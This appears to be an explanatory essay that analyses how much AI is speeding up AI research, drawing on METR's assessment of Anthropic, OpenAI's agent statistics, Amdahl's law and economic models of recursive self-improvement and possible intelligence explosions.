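Twenty-four human experts did the tasks under the same rules, with at least two experts per task. Two measures compare the AI system with the best human attempt at each task. The compute multiplier compares how much GPU time the expert and the system need to reach the same score. If the expert needs 40 hours and the system needs 20, the multiplier is 2. The performance multiplier compares how far their final scores improve on a deliberately poor starting solution.

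Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest compute multiplier, 2.30, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Its performance multiplier was only 1.14. It therefore needed less than half as much GPU time as the best experts, but its final results were only slightly better.

The compute multiplier of the leading models doubled every 14 months until December 2025, and has doubled about every 3.0 months since. But the performance multiplier has doubled every 14.6 months since 2023, with no clear change of pace.

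Diminishing returns can explain most of this difference. The first experiments on a problem usually bring large improvements and the later ones small improvements. Suppose the score after $h$ hours is proportional to

$$h^{0.2}.$$

A researcher who is twice as efficient then finishes with a score only $2^{0.2} \approx 1.15$ times as high. Doubling the final score requires being $2^5 = 32$ times as efficient, which takes five doublings. At three months per doubling, that is 15 months, very close to the measured 14.6.

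The exponent is illustrative, but recent results fit it reasonably well. From GPT-5.2 to Opus 5.5, the compute multiplier rose about eightfold, from 0.28 to 2.30, while the performance multiplier rose about 1.6-fold, from 0.70 to 1.14. The gap was smaller between GPT-4 and GPT-5, when the compute multiplier rose about 4-fold and the performance multiplier about 2.4-fold. The weaker models were probably still on the steep part of the curve, where a small gain in skill raises the score a lot.

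So the three-month figure is the relevant one for a laboratory that wants to save GPU time, and the 14.6-month figure for one that wants better final results. The three-month trend covers less than a year, and its confidence interval runs from 1.7 to 5.0 months.

The run records show some of the weaknesses that Kirgis and colleagues found. The best human researchers began by measuring how much results varied between identical runs, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check the result. People cancelled about 11 per cent of the experiments they proposed, compared with 7 per cent for Opus 5.5 and 3 per cent for Fable 5.1. Fable 5.1 usually cancelled experiments only because of bugs.

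Jaffe and Sherburn had a language model classify 540 of the AI systems' final submissions by originality. None contained a component that was new to the literature. None of the human submissions did either, so 40 hours on a fixed problem may be too little time for anyone to invent much.

They also tested directly how much a visible score matters. In altered versions of four tasks, the Researcher knew that a hidden score existed but not how it was calculated. The compute multiplier of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and that of the older Opus 4.5 from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. If the effect is real, losing the score roughly halves a system's efficiency, a large penalty but much milder than the failures in the shadow evaluations. One reason may be that the Researcher still knew what kind of thing to build and could write its own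 tests, as both models did in almost every run.

### Whether judgement will lag behind

One view is that research judgement is a separate skill and will improve more slowly than coding because it is hard to train. Reinforcement learning needs a grader, and nobody has a quick way to grade the choice of a research question. Even experts often disagree about it. For TASTE, a benchmark published in August 2026, Anthropic asked AI safety researchers which research proposals they preferred. At first, other researchers agreed with those preferences only 53 per cent of the time. Agreement rose to 68 per cent after the researchers discussed their disagreements and Anthropic kept only the judgements they were confident about. Claude Fable 5 reached 60 per cent on the finished benchmark, for which Anthropic filtered the judgements further.

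Predicting results is another part of judgement, because a researcher who knows how an experiment will turn out doesn't need to run it. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from TasteVal. The models' predictions have improved steadily since 2024, but much more slowly than the compute multiplier. If the trend continues, the models will close 90 per cent of the gap between a simple guess and the best possible prediction in about 2030.

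The other view is that judgement improves along with other AI capabilities. TasteVal supports this for designing and interpreting experiments, where the leading systems went from well below the best experts to above them in under a year. The TASTE result is also less discouraging than it looks, since Fable 5 scored only 48 per cent when it spent little effort on each answer. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) note that AI systems are already better than experts at predicting which research ideas will work in some situations. They also acknowledge that nobody has data on which research tasks will stay hard to automate.

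A system with mediocre judgement can also compensate by trying more ideas. Suppose one in five of an expert's ideas works, but only one in 50 of an agent's. On average, the agent needs 45 more attempts than the expert to find an idea that works. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, an attempt took about half an hour on one GPU, so the extra attempts would take less than a day and cost perhaps $60 in computing. If each attempt were a three-month training run, doing the extra attempts one after another would take more than 11 years.

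Running more experiments can replace judgement when each experiment is small and has a trustworthy score. It helps little with the largest training runs or with choosing a research question. TasteVal doesn't measure how well agents choose questions, and the shadow evaluations gave agents a question to work on, so neither study shows whether an agent can find a problem worth six days of work.

The evidence that agents can't abandon a dead end may also be going out of date. Opus 4.8, which ran the main shadow evaluations, has a compute multiplier of 0.84 on TasteVal, a little over a third of Opus 5.5's. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat their evaluation with newer models and more papers. If the newer models design better experiments but still spend five days defending an idea that failed on the first day, that would be strong evidence that judgement is a separate skill.

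## How much faster AI development has become

An agent with mediocre judgement can still save a researcher hours of coding, so AI development could speed up long before any system can run a whole research project. AI companies have published many relevant figures, but these are easy to misread because they measure four different things.

### Four different measures

Suppose a researcher at an AI company works 40 hours a week, 16 of them writing code and 24 planning, studying results and sitting in meetings. She then starts using a coding agent.

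Soon the share of her code written by AI reaches 90 per cent. She still has to tell the agent what she wants and check its work, so her coding time falls only from 16 hours to four. The agent also finishes five of the 20 tasks on her list without help, so the share of tasks automated is 25 per cent.

The same week's work now takes her 28 hours. Her uplift, which is how much more she gets done with AI than without it, is 40/28, or about 1.4.

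Acceleration is how much faster AI capabilities improve than they did in a stated earlier period. If all her colleagues have the same uplift, the company's research goes 1.4 times as fast. But the company's models also improve because it trains them with more compute every year, and coding agents don't change that. If research and extra compute used to contribute equally, the acceleration is

$$0.5 \times 1.43 + 0.5 \times 1 \approx 1.2.$$

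The company could truthfully announce that AI writes 90 per cent of its code, even though its models improve only about 20 per cent faster than before.

### Amdahl's law

The limit on the researcher's uplift is an example of Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, who argued in 1967 that adding processors to a computer helps only with the part of a job they can share. Suppose a job takes one unit of time. A fraction $f$ of that time goes $s$ times faster, and the rest stays the same. The job now takes $(1-f) + f/s$, so the whole job goes faster by a factor of

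$$\frac{1}{(1-f) + f/s}.$$

If 80 per cent of the work goes ten times faster, the whole job takes 0.2 + 0.08 = 0.28 of the original time, making it about 3.6 times faster. Even if that 80 per cent took no time, the other 20 per cent would limit the overall speedup to five times.

Improving an agent at work it already does well soon adds little to overall speed. If the 80 per cent were done 100 times faster instead of 10, the overall speed-up would rise from 3.6 to 4.8. Extending the original tenfold gain to 90 per cent of the work would instead raise it to 5.3.

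Amdahl's law assumes that the job stays the same, but people do more of a task when it becomes faster. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), a researcher at Anthropic told METR that some experiments used to go undone because coding a single idea could take up to two days, and that people now test many more ideas. The extra experiments have some value, so the law can understate the benefit, but they are probably worth less on average than the experiments people already considered worth two days.

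### More code and more output

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) states that Claude wrote over 80 per cent of the code the company merged (accepted into its shared codebase) in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. This share alone is almost no evidence of a speedup, because it would be the same if people had spent as long checking the code as they once spent writing it, and the uplift would then be 1, meaning no gain.

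The amount of code is more informative. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculates from this that if each line is as good and as concise as before, coding agents alone must have more than doubled a researcher's total output under every economic model he tried. He notes that some of his colleagues disagree.

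Researchers can merge eight times as much code without doing eight times as much research. Suppose coding once took half of a researcher's time and every project needed a fixed amount of code. By Amdahl's law, even instant coding could then only double the number of projects she completes, so she would merge at most twice as much code. To merge eight times as much, she would have to put at least four times as much code into each project. Some of the extra code may be useful, such as code for additional experiments and better tools, and some may just be longer than necessary.

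Studies of software developers in general have found a large gap between code and results. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI tools raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). Downloads did not rise to match. In *Speed at the Cost of Quality*, Hao He, Courtney Miller and colleagues compared open-source projects that adopted the AI code editor Cursor with similar projects that did not. The adopters produced code much faster at first, but this gain faded, while their code remained more complex and continued to trigger more warnings from automatic code checkers. The study also found evidence that this poorer code slowed later work.

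These results may not carry over to AI companies. Researchers there often throw code away after an experiment, so it matters less if the code is messy.

Experiments can measure AI's effect on developers' speed more directly. In early 2025, METR randomly decided whether experienced open-source developers could use AI on each task. The developers took 19 per cent longer with AI, yet afterwards believed it had made them about 20 per cent faster. METR (2026) reported in February that newer tools do seem to speed developers up, but that this kind of trial had become unreliable. Some developers would no longer take part, or held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, so the trial probably missed some of the largest gains.

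### Tasks that agents complete

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's staff were writing more code and running more experiments, but the company said overall progress probably wouldn't increase as much, because AI research has many possible bottlenecks.

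OpenAI estimates that between March and October, its agents' success rate doubled from 23 to 46 per cent on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and rose from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. It warns that staff may have changed which tasks they delegate as the models improved. The figures would understate the agents' improvement if staff moved on to harder tasks, and overstate it if staff learned to avoid tasks that agents do badly.

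The Russian news site ixbt.com reports more of OpenAI's data in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 29 per cent of those that involved building environments for training and testing models. Their lowest success rate was 25 per cent, on tasks involving the software that runs finished models.

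The median researcher's agents cost about $2,400 a day in October at list prices, up from $1,500 in September. The agents worked 5.7 eight-hour days for every day the researcher worked, up from 0.5 previously. These figures measure the resources used in research, so they would also rise if agents spent longer on failed attempts. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* reports that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

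OpenAI's staff still credited people with most of the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. Researchers in post-training and safety credited people with all of them. Some pretraining researchers had developed ideas together with Codex, and one said the agent had suggested important ones.

Anthropic has published a broader measure, an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads". In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, it put this share at under 1 per cent in February and 26 per cent in August. People still supervise the work that Claude leads. Anthropic's own models made the ratings, so a change in how the models rate work could look like a change in the work itself.

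If the 26 per cent refers to the time people used to spend, and this work now takes them no time, Amdahl's law gives an uplift of 1/0.74, or about 1.35, assuming nothing else changed. The actual uplift could be much larger, because Claude also helps with work that people lead. Anthropic's staff told METR that this is the main way AI speeds up their research.

### METR's study of Anthropic

None of these figures shows how much faster a company's models are improving. Showing that requires measuring its best models over time, including unreleased ones. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, is the most detailed outside attempt to do this.

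From 12 August to 29 October, METR examined Anthropic's benchmark scores for unreleased models and its data on training compute, headcount, staff surveys and spending on agents. It also interviewed about 15 employees. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself, and Anthropic withheld a small amount of information that it considered too sensitive. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* notes that METR depends on donations and accepts no payment for its work, although AI companies give it access to their models.

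METR's main yardstick was the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The research group Epoch AI designed the ECI to combine many benchmarks into one score for each trained model. It uses item response theory, a method originally developed for marking exams. In simplified form, a model with capability $C$ should get a score of

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(C - D)}}$$

on a benchmark of difficulty $D$, where $a$ describes how sharply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50 per cent. A computer finds the capabilities and difficulties that best fit all the known scores. Models therefore don't all have to take the same tests, and researchers can add harder benchmarks once the old ones become too easy.

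hugobowne, in *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's documentation, says that the company's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few scores connect the internal benchmarks to the public ones, so an AECI score isn't directly comparable to a public ECI score.

One can measure acceleration by fitting a straight line to the scores before a certain date and another to the scores after it, then dividing the second slope by the first. If scores rose by ten points a year before the date and by 19 points a year after it, the acceleration would be 1.9. METR estimates that Anthropic's acceleration since October 2025 is also 1.9, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, Anthropic would make as much progress in one year as it previously made in nearly two.

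Including Anthropic's latest internal models changed the estimate, which was about 1.7 without them, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three unreleased models, whose training finished between July and October. Mowshowitz concedes that, with public models alone, one could argue for a single jump with Claude Mythos and no lasting change of pace.

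Other choices in the analysis affect the result even more.

| Basis of the estimate | Acceleration |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of AECI scores | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other assumptions about how benchmark difficulty is distributed | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Other companies' models included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement, including redacted evidence | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

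The 1.1 to 2.9 range and the 1.4 come from *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). The assumption about difficulty matters because capability has no natural unit. Suppose one model gains ten points over its predecessor by solving moderately hard problems, and the next gains ten by solving very hard ones. Those gains are equal only if the index spaces the moderately hard and very hard problems correctly. Brinsa reports that most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well. The confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 doesn't include this uncertainty, so the estimate is less precise than the interval suggests.

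The lower figure with other companies' models may mean that Anthropic was partly catching up. METR thinks Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later rise look too large.

OpenAI's own figures show a much smaller change. OpenAI measured progress of 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on its internal version of the ECI, about 1.2 times Epoch AI's estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024. The comparison is rough because the two figures come from different versions of the index and from overlapping periods, but it gives little reason to assume that the whole industry has doubled its pace.

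METR also says its estimate could be too low, because some of Anthropic's growth rates had risen further in recent months and the AECI has sometimes grown more slowly than the models' real-world effects. The team's expectations probably did not push the estimate up, since Mowshowitz says they had not expected a substantial acceleration.

### How much of it was due to AI

AI capabilities can improve faster for reasons other than AI doing the research, such as a company hiring better researchers, buying more compute or having one very good idea. Epoch AI found that several measures of AI capability had already begun to rise faster in 2024, seemingly when companies introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

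METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's acceleration. It thinks factors other than AI played a large role in late 2025. This fits Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which attributed the gains the company could identify to human research. By October 2026, however, METR judged that AI accounted for roughly 80 per cent of the acceleration. If the total acceleration is a factor of 1.9, AI added about 0.7 and everything else about 0.2.

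The 80 per cent figure is a subjective estimate. Anthropic's staff did not agree on AI's share, and one of the researchers METR interviewed said hiring was probably the biggest factor.

Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning. METR wrote a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic, which could redact anything that wasn't public, removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to say where they depended on redacted evidence. It acknowledges that readers must rely on its judgement far more than is ideal. Readers can at least partly assess the benchmark result, because METR could describe the method, but the reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI were redacted.

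Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, defended the redactions in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. He also wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up research.

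### Twelvefold uplift and twofold acceleration

Anthropic's employees reported a far larger effect on their own work. In informal emoji polls on Slack, they estimated on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. Their average estimate for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier was about half that.

The two figures can both be right if much of what determines the pace of progress has not sped up. An experiment that takes ten minutes to write instead of two hours may still run for three days. Suppose AI explains the whole acceleration of 1.9, and that it makes a fraction $f$ of the work 12 times faster. Amdahl's law gives

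$$\frac{1}{(1-f) + f/12} = 1.9, \qquad \text{so} \qquad f \approx 0.52.$$

About 52 per cent of the work would have to go 12 times faster. With METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8, the share would range from 36 to 70 per cent. If AI explains only 80 per cent of the acceleration, the share falls to about 46 per cent.

This calculation assumes that all progress comes from people's work. If half of the earlier progress came from extra training compute, as in the example of the researcher, research would have to go 2.8 times as fast for overall progress to be 1.9 times as fast. That would require about 70 per cent of the research work to go 12 times as fast.

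Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study or see the unredacted report, uses a different method in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). She starts from the same point about compute. If better methods used to supply half to two thirds of progress, they would have to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast for total progress to double. Because the size of the acceleration is uncertain, she uses a range of 2 to 3.

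Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and compute for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two are equally important, in the sense that

$$\text{pace of discovery} = \sqrt{\text{labour} \times \text{experiment compute}}.$$

If AI doesn't change the supply of compute, doubling the pace takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine. She raises her estimate to about ten because the easiest discoveries come first, and points out that this is close to the figure the staff give.

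The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the result depends heavily on the assumption that labour and compute matter equally. If the pace of discovery is proportional to labour to the power of one third instead of one half, making discovery 2.5 times as fast takes about 16 times as much labour. If the power is two thirds, it takes about four times as much. Cotra says that an uplift well above or below ten is plausible.

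There are also good reasons to doubt the polls. METR regards them as very loose evidence, and its 2025 trial showed that developers can be wrong even about whether AI makes them faster or slower. The word "productive" is also ambiguous. In a survey by METR (2026), people reported that AI tools made them about three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) criticised an earlier survey of the company's staff for its small sample and the framing of its questions, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no".

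Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposes a stricter definition of a fourfold uplift. Anthropic's AI systems would have to benefit the company as much as having every technical employee do everything four times faster, including thinking and meetings, without any AI. The post argues that Mythos was very unlikely to have provided this much uplift.

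OpenAI asked 101 members of its research staff what they would give up for three months to keep the best coding agents, a question that makes exaggeration harder. The median answer was 40 per cent of their team's headcount or 30 per cent of its compute. If a team with agents and 60 per cent of its people does as much as the full team without agents, the agents multiply each person's work by 1/0.6, or about 1.7. This is well short of 12. The comparison isn't exact, because the two figures come from different companies' staff and the people who remain would probably have more compute each. But it suggests that the answers depend a great deal on which question is asked.

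### The sceptical reading

Naam draws a more sceptical conclusion from OpenAI's data. He finds that the length of task its agents could complete in real work, at an 80 per cent success rate, grew far more slowly between June and October than METR's time horizons or *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of runaway AI progress, would predict. Naam argues that the gap is still widening, and that data from Google also shows real work to be messier than benchmarks.

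His argument doesn't directly contradict METR's result. An agent that fails at most day-long tasks can still save its user a lot of time on short ones, and AI models can improve twice as fast without first becoming good at messy work. He also used little or no data from Anthropic because the company had not published the kind of detail that OpenAI had, so his comparison can't show whether Anthropic's development has sped up.

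The doubling in pace may not apply to every kind of task. The AECI consists largely of tasks with checkable answers, and METR limits its conclusion to "well-specified tasks". Epoch AI similarly warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks that are harder to verify. If half of a research assistant's value comes from work that no benchmark covers, and that half has improved at the old pace, then a doubling on the AECI would mean that overall progress is 1.5 times as fast.

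A good test would be to give several generations of models the same real research tasks and have people judge the results. OpenAI's success rates come closest to this, but the mix of tasks can change from month to month. OpenAI also recommends in its reports that AI companies track and publish signs of recursive self-improvement, which would make it easier to tell whether Anthropic is unusual.

### Anthropic's acceleration threshold

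Whether the acceleration is 1.7 or 2.1 matters to Anthropic because of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the document that sets out how it will manage dangerous capabilities. The July 2026 version contains a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to Cotra, it has two conditions:

- Anthropic observes or expects overall capabilities to progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI research.
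- It is plausible that the automation of AI research caused this, and not faster growth in compute or other inputs.

In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa describes a less definite private version, with a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the real figure exceeded two. METR calculated a speed-up factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report.

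METR concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its models of 15 July were low, but METR thinks it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

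In early November, Anthropic stated in its stock market listing filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. A few days later, Cotra argued that Anthropic had already met it. She interpreted METR's report as showing that Anthropic's capabilities had progressed about twice as fast for a year, and that AI was probably the main reason the faster pace had continued.

The wording of the threshold can support both positions. An estimate of 1.9 is just under two, but the policy also counts acceleration that Anthropic expects. The baseline is uncertain too. METR compared progress over the past year with progress from March 2024 to October 2025, while the policy's baseline is the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. If Anthropic improved faster in some earlier period, recent progress would be less than 1.9 times the policy's baseline.

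The second condition is also unclear when the acceleration has several causes. If AI is responsible for 80 per cent of the acceleration, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate. That is not enough if AI has to double the pace by itself, but total progress could still meet the threshold if AI only has to be the main cause. Cotra's case is reasonable under the looser interpretation, and METR's more cautious "plausible" seems closer to what the public evidence supports.

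McCandlish said on 5 November that Anthropic planned to publish its own analysis in the coming weeks, including where the company stands in relation to its Responsible Scaling Policy.

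## Whether faster research feeds on itself

METR estimates that Anthropic's progress has nearly doubled in pace. The estimate doesn't show whether the pace will settle at this new level or whether each improvement will bring the next one sooner.

The idea that AI research might keep speeding up is an old one. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'" (quoted in Ord 2026, *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*).

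Good's "unquestionably" is too strong. Suppose a machine designs a successor that is 10 per cent better, the successor designs one that is 5 per cent better than itself, and the gain keeps halving. Every machine is better than its designer, but none is more than about 21 per cent better than the first. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) also points out that Good's conclusion may fail if ideas get harder to find or if some other input holds up the work.

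If a company gives its researchers a tool that doubles their speed, and the tool never changes, progress gets a one-time speed-up to twice its former rate. The process becomes recursive self-improvement when the research also improves the tool. An intelligence explosion further requires the gains from the better tool to outweigh the growing difficulty of the research.

Researchers define the explosion differently. Chan and colleagues use the term for AI compressing years of progress into months or less. Cunningham and colleagues reserve it for capabilities that become infinite in finite time, and they mostly study a weaker condition, self-sustaining acceleration, in which progress keeps getting faster without more people, chips or other outside inputs. Even a constant speed-up can matter a great deal. Ord notes that a tenfold one would bring a decade of progress every year.

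### A model of the feedback

The standard model adapts one that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to explain how new ideas drive economic growth. It holds hardware fixed and assumes that AI systems do all the research. Let $S$ be software efficiency, the amount of AI work a company gets from a given amount of compute. Its proportional growth rate is

$$\frac{1}{S}\frac{dS}{dt} = c\,L^{\lambda}S^{-\beta}.$$

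Here $L$ is the amount of research labour and $c$ is a constant. The exponent $\lambda$ describes how well researchers work in parallel. It is 1 if doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress, and lower if researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent $\beta$ describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If it is 1, each doubling of efficiency halves the growth rate that the same researchers can achieve.

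With human researchers, $L$ grows only as fast as the company can hire. With AI researchers on fixed hardware, a doubling of efficiency lets the company run twice as many of them, so $L$ is proportional to $S$. The growth rate is then proportional to

$$S^{\lambda-\beta}.$$

Progress speeds up if $\lambda$ is larger than $\beta$ and slows down if $\lambda$ is smaller. Researchers usually express this as the returns to research, $r = \lambda/\beta$, so the threshold is $r = 1$.

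Each doubling of efficiency takes $2^{\beta-\lambda}$ times as long as the one before. With $\lambda = 1$ and $r = 1.2$, $\beta$ is about 0.83 and each doubling takes 0.89 times as long as the last. With $r = 0.7$, $\beta$ is about 1.43 and each doubling takes 1.35 times as long. If the first doubling takes a year, a thousandfold gain (ten doublings) takes about six years with $r = 1.2$, ten years with $r = 1$, and more than 50 years with $r = 0.7$.

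With $r = 1.2$, the formula gives infinitely many doublings within about nine years. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this. Efficiency has physical limits, so $r$ must eventually fall below 1, and the model can at best describe a limited period.

Full automation would also bring a large, one-time initial speed-up. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough compute to generate about $10^{13}$ tokens a day. In one set of AI research tasks, models used about 500,000 tokens on runs of up to eight hours, roughly a person's working day. Dividing the daily total by the tokens used per run gives 20 million automated researchers, and Chan and colleagues allow for ten times more or fewer. The estimate assumes that an expert-level system would cost no more to run than today's systems. OpenAI would presumably also have to divert much of this compute from its customers.

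Ord objects that such a model describes a "labour explosion", because it includes more researchers but not smarter ones. A company could also use its gains to train a more capable system, so he treats the model as something of a lower bound. But nobody knows how many ordinary researchers one brilliant researcher is worth, so the more realistic version is very hard to write down.

### What the estimates of r rest on

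Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson applied this test to AI research in a 2025 report. The evidence on $r$ is historical, since no company has yet automated all its research. When efficiency and research effort both grow steadily, $r$ is roughly the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. Cunningham and colleagues assume that both have been tripling every year, which gives $r = 1$, on the dividing line.

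They also list other estimates of how fast efficiency improves. The table shows what each would imply if research effort still triples every year.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Implied r |
|---|---|
| 1.5 times (pretraining, small networks) | 0.37 |
| 2.5 times (pretraining, leading networks) | 0.83 |
| 3 times (pretraining) | 1.00 |
| 3.5 times (whole development process) | 1.14 |
| 10 times (whole development process) | 2.10 |

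So $r$ can be well below 1 or well above it, depending on which published estimate of a single input is used. Research effort is uncertain too. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute running internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If effort is now growing much faster than before but efficiency is not, $r$ is lower than the historical figures suggest.

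Chan and colleagues rely on a 2025 analysis by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who found central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 in three areas of AI research. The 90 per cent intervals were 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21, so two of the three include values below 1. Ho and Whitfill measured labour by counting the people who had published papers in each area, and the result depends on how the area is defined.

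The historical data also come from a period when companies were rapidly adding compute. Some improvements, including the transformer, help large networks much more than small ones, so part of the apparent progress in software may have depended on having more hardware. If so, $r$ would be lower on fixed hardware. But most estimates leave out progress in post-training and in the tools around a model, and including it could raise $r$.

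Chan and colleagues use the average of Ho and Whitfill's results to calculate how quickly progress could speed up after full automation. They use $\lambda = 1.40$ and $\beta = 1.01$, so each doubling takes 0.76 times as long as the last. If the first takes 4.5 months, the pace of progress rises tenfold in about 17 months.

But a $\lambda$ of 1.40 means that twice as many researchers make more than twice the progress, while Ord treats 1 as the upper limit because of duplicated work. With $\lambda = 1$ and the same $r$, the tenfold rise takes about 23 months and requires a nearly 4,000-fold gain in efficiency instead of a 360-fold one. Eth and Davidson are among the paper's 22 authors, so its support for their kind of model is not independent.

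### When compute holds up the research

Twenty million automated researchers would still have to test their ideas, and experiments take compute. Economists describe how two inputs combine with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution. For labour $L$ and experimental compute $K$ with equal weights, research output is

$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}L^{\rho} + \tfrac{1}{2}K^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}.$$

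The elasticity $\sigma$ says how easily one input can replace the other. Above 1 they are substitutes, and below 1 they are complements, like drivers and vans. Suppose both inputs start at 1. With $\sigma = 0.5$, the formula becomes

$$Y = \frac{2LK}{L+K}.$$

If compute stays at 1, output approaches 2 as labour grows without limit. Unlimited labour therefore only doubles output, just as in Amdahl's law when half of a job can speed up. Other elasticities give very different results:

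| Elasticity | Output with 10 times the labour | With 100 times | With unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 2.7 | 5.3 | 16 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | No limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | No limit |

If the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute is below 1, the feedback eventually ends on fixed hardware, even if $r$ is well above 1. Once labour is abundant, adding more contributes almost nothing, while ideas continue to get harder to find. But with an elasticity of 0.8, research can still speed up sixteenfold first, so the fact that labour and compute are complements doesn't rule out a large speed-up.

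Chan and colleagues argue that more labour could speed up research a great deal, because progress would probably slow dramatically if today's researchers were ten times fewer or slower. But such a slowdown would be weak evidence about the elasticity. With $\sigma = 0.5$, a tenth of the labour would cut output to 18 per cent of its current level, while ten times the labour would raise it only 1.8-fold.

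The main attempt to estimate the elasticity, *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025), used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Labour and compute were substitutes in the basic version of the estimate, but complements in a version that took account of the size of leading models.

The difference comes from how compute for research is measured. If a company has 100 times as much compute but its largest training run has also grown 100-fold, it can't run more experiments near full size than before. If small experiments are good enough, it can run 100 times as many. More efficient software doesn't by itself remove the limit on experiments near full size, because it reduces the compute needed for experiments and for the next frontier run by the same proportion.

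Researchers can already predict some results of large runs from very small ones, and automated researchers might learn to do this better. Companies may also be able to choose their experiments more carefully, which could save a lot of compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and only 10 per cent to final training runs. But companies can't rely on small runs alone, because some methods help small networks and harm large ones, as the earlier examples show.

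Progress would continue even with a severe bottleneck, because the supply of AI chips has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, but the pace would depend on that supply.

The same reasoning applies to any task that AI cannot do. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research as many complementary tasks. In the model, better technology gets more research out of each unit of compute and shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do. By Amdahl's law, halving that share doubles the maximum overall speed-up. The model deliberately leaves out shortages of compute for experiments and training, so it addresses only whether AI labour can replace human labour.

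### Whether the feedback is strong enough now

AI doesn't have to do all the research for the feedback to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues' condition for partly automated research is that the product of three quantities exceeds 1:

$$r \times \varepsilon_{\text{research}} \times \varepsilon_{\text{capability}} > 1.$$

Here $\varepsilon_{\text{research}}$ measures how strongly research effort responds to better AI, and $\varepsilon_{\text{capability}}$ measures how strongly capability responds to more efficient software. With $r = 1$, research effort has to more than double every time efficiency doubles. Data from Epoch AI suggest that doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so each point has to raise research effort by about 15 per cent.

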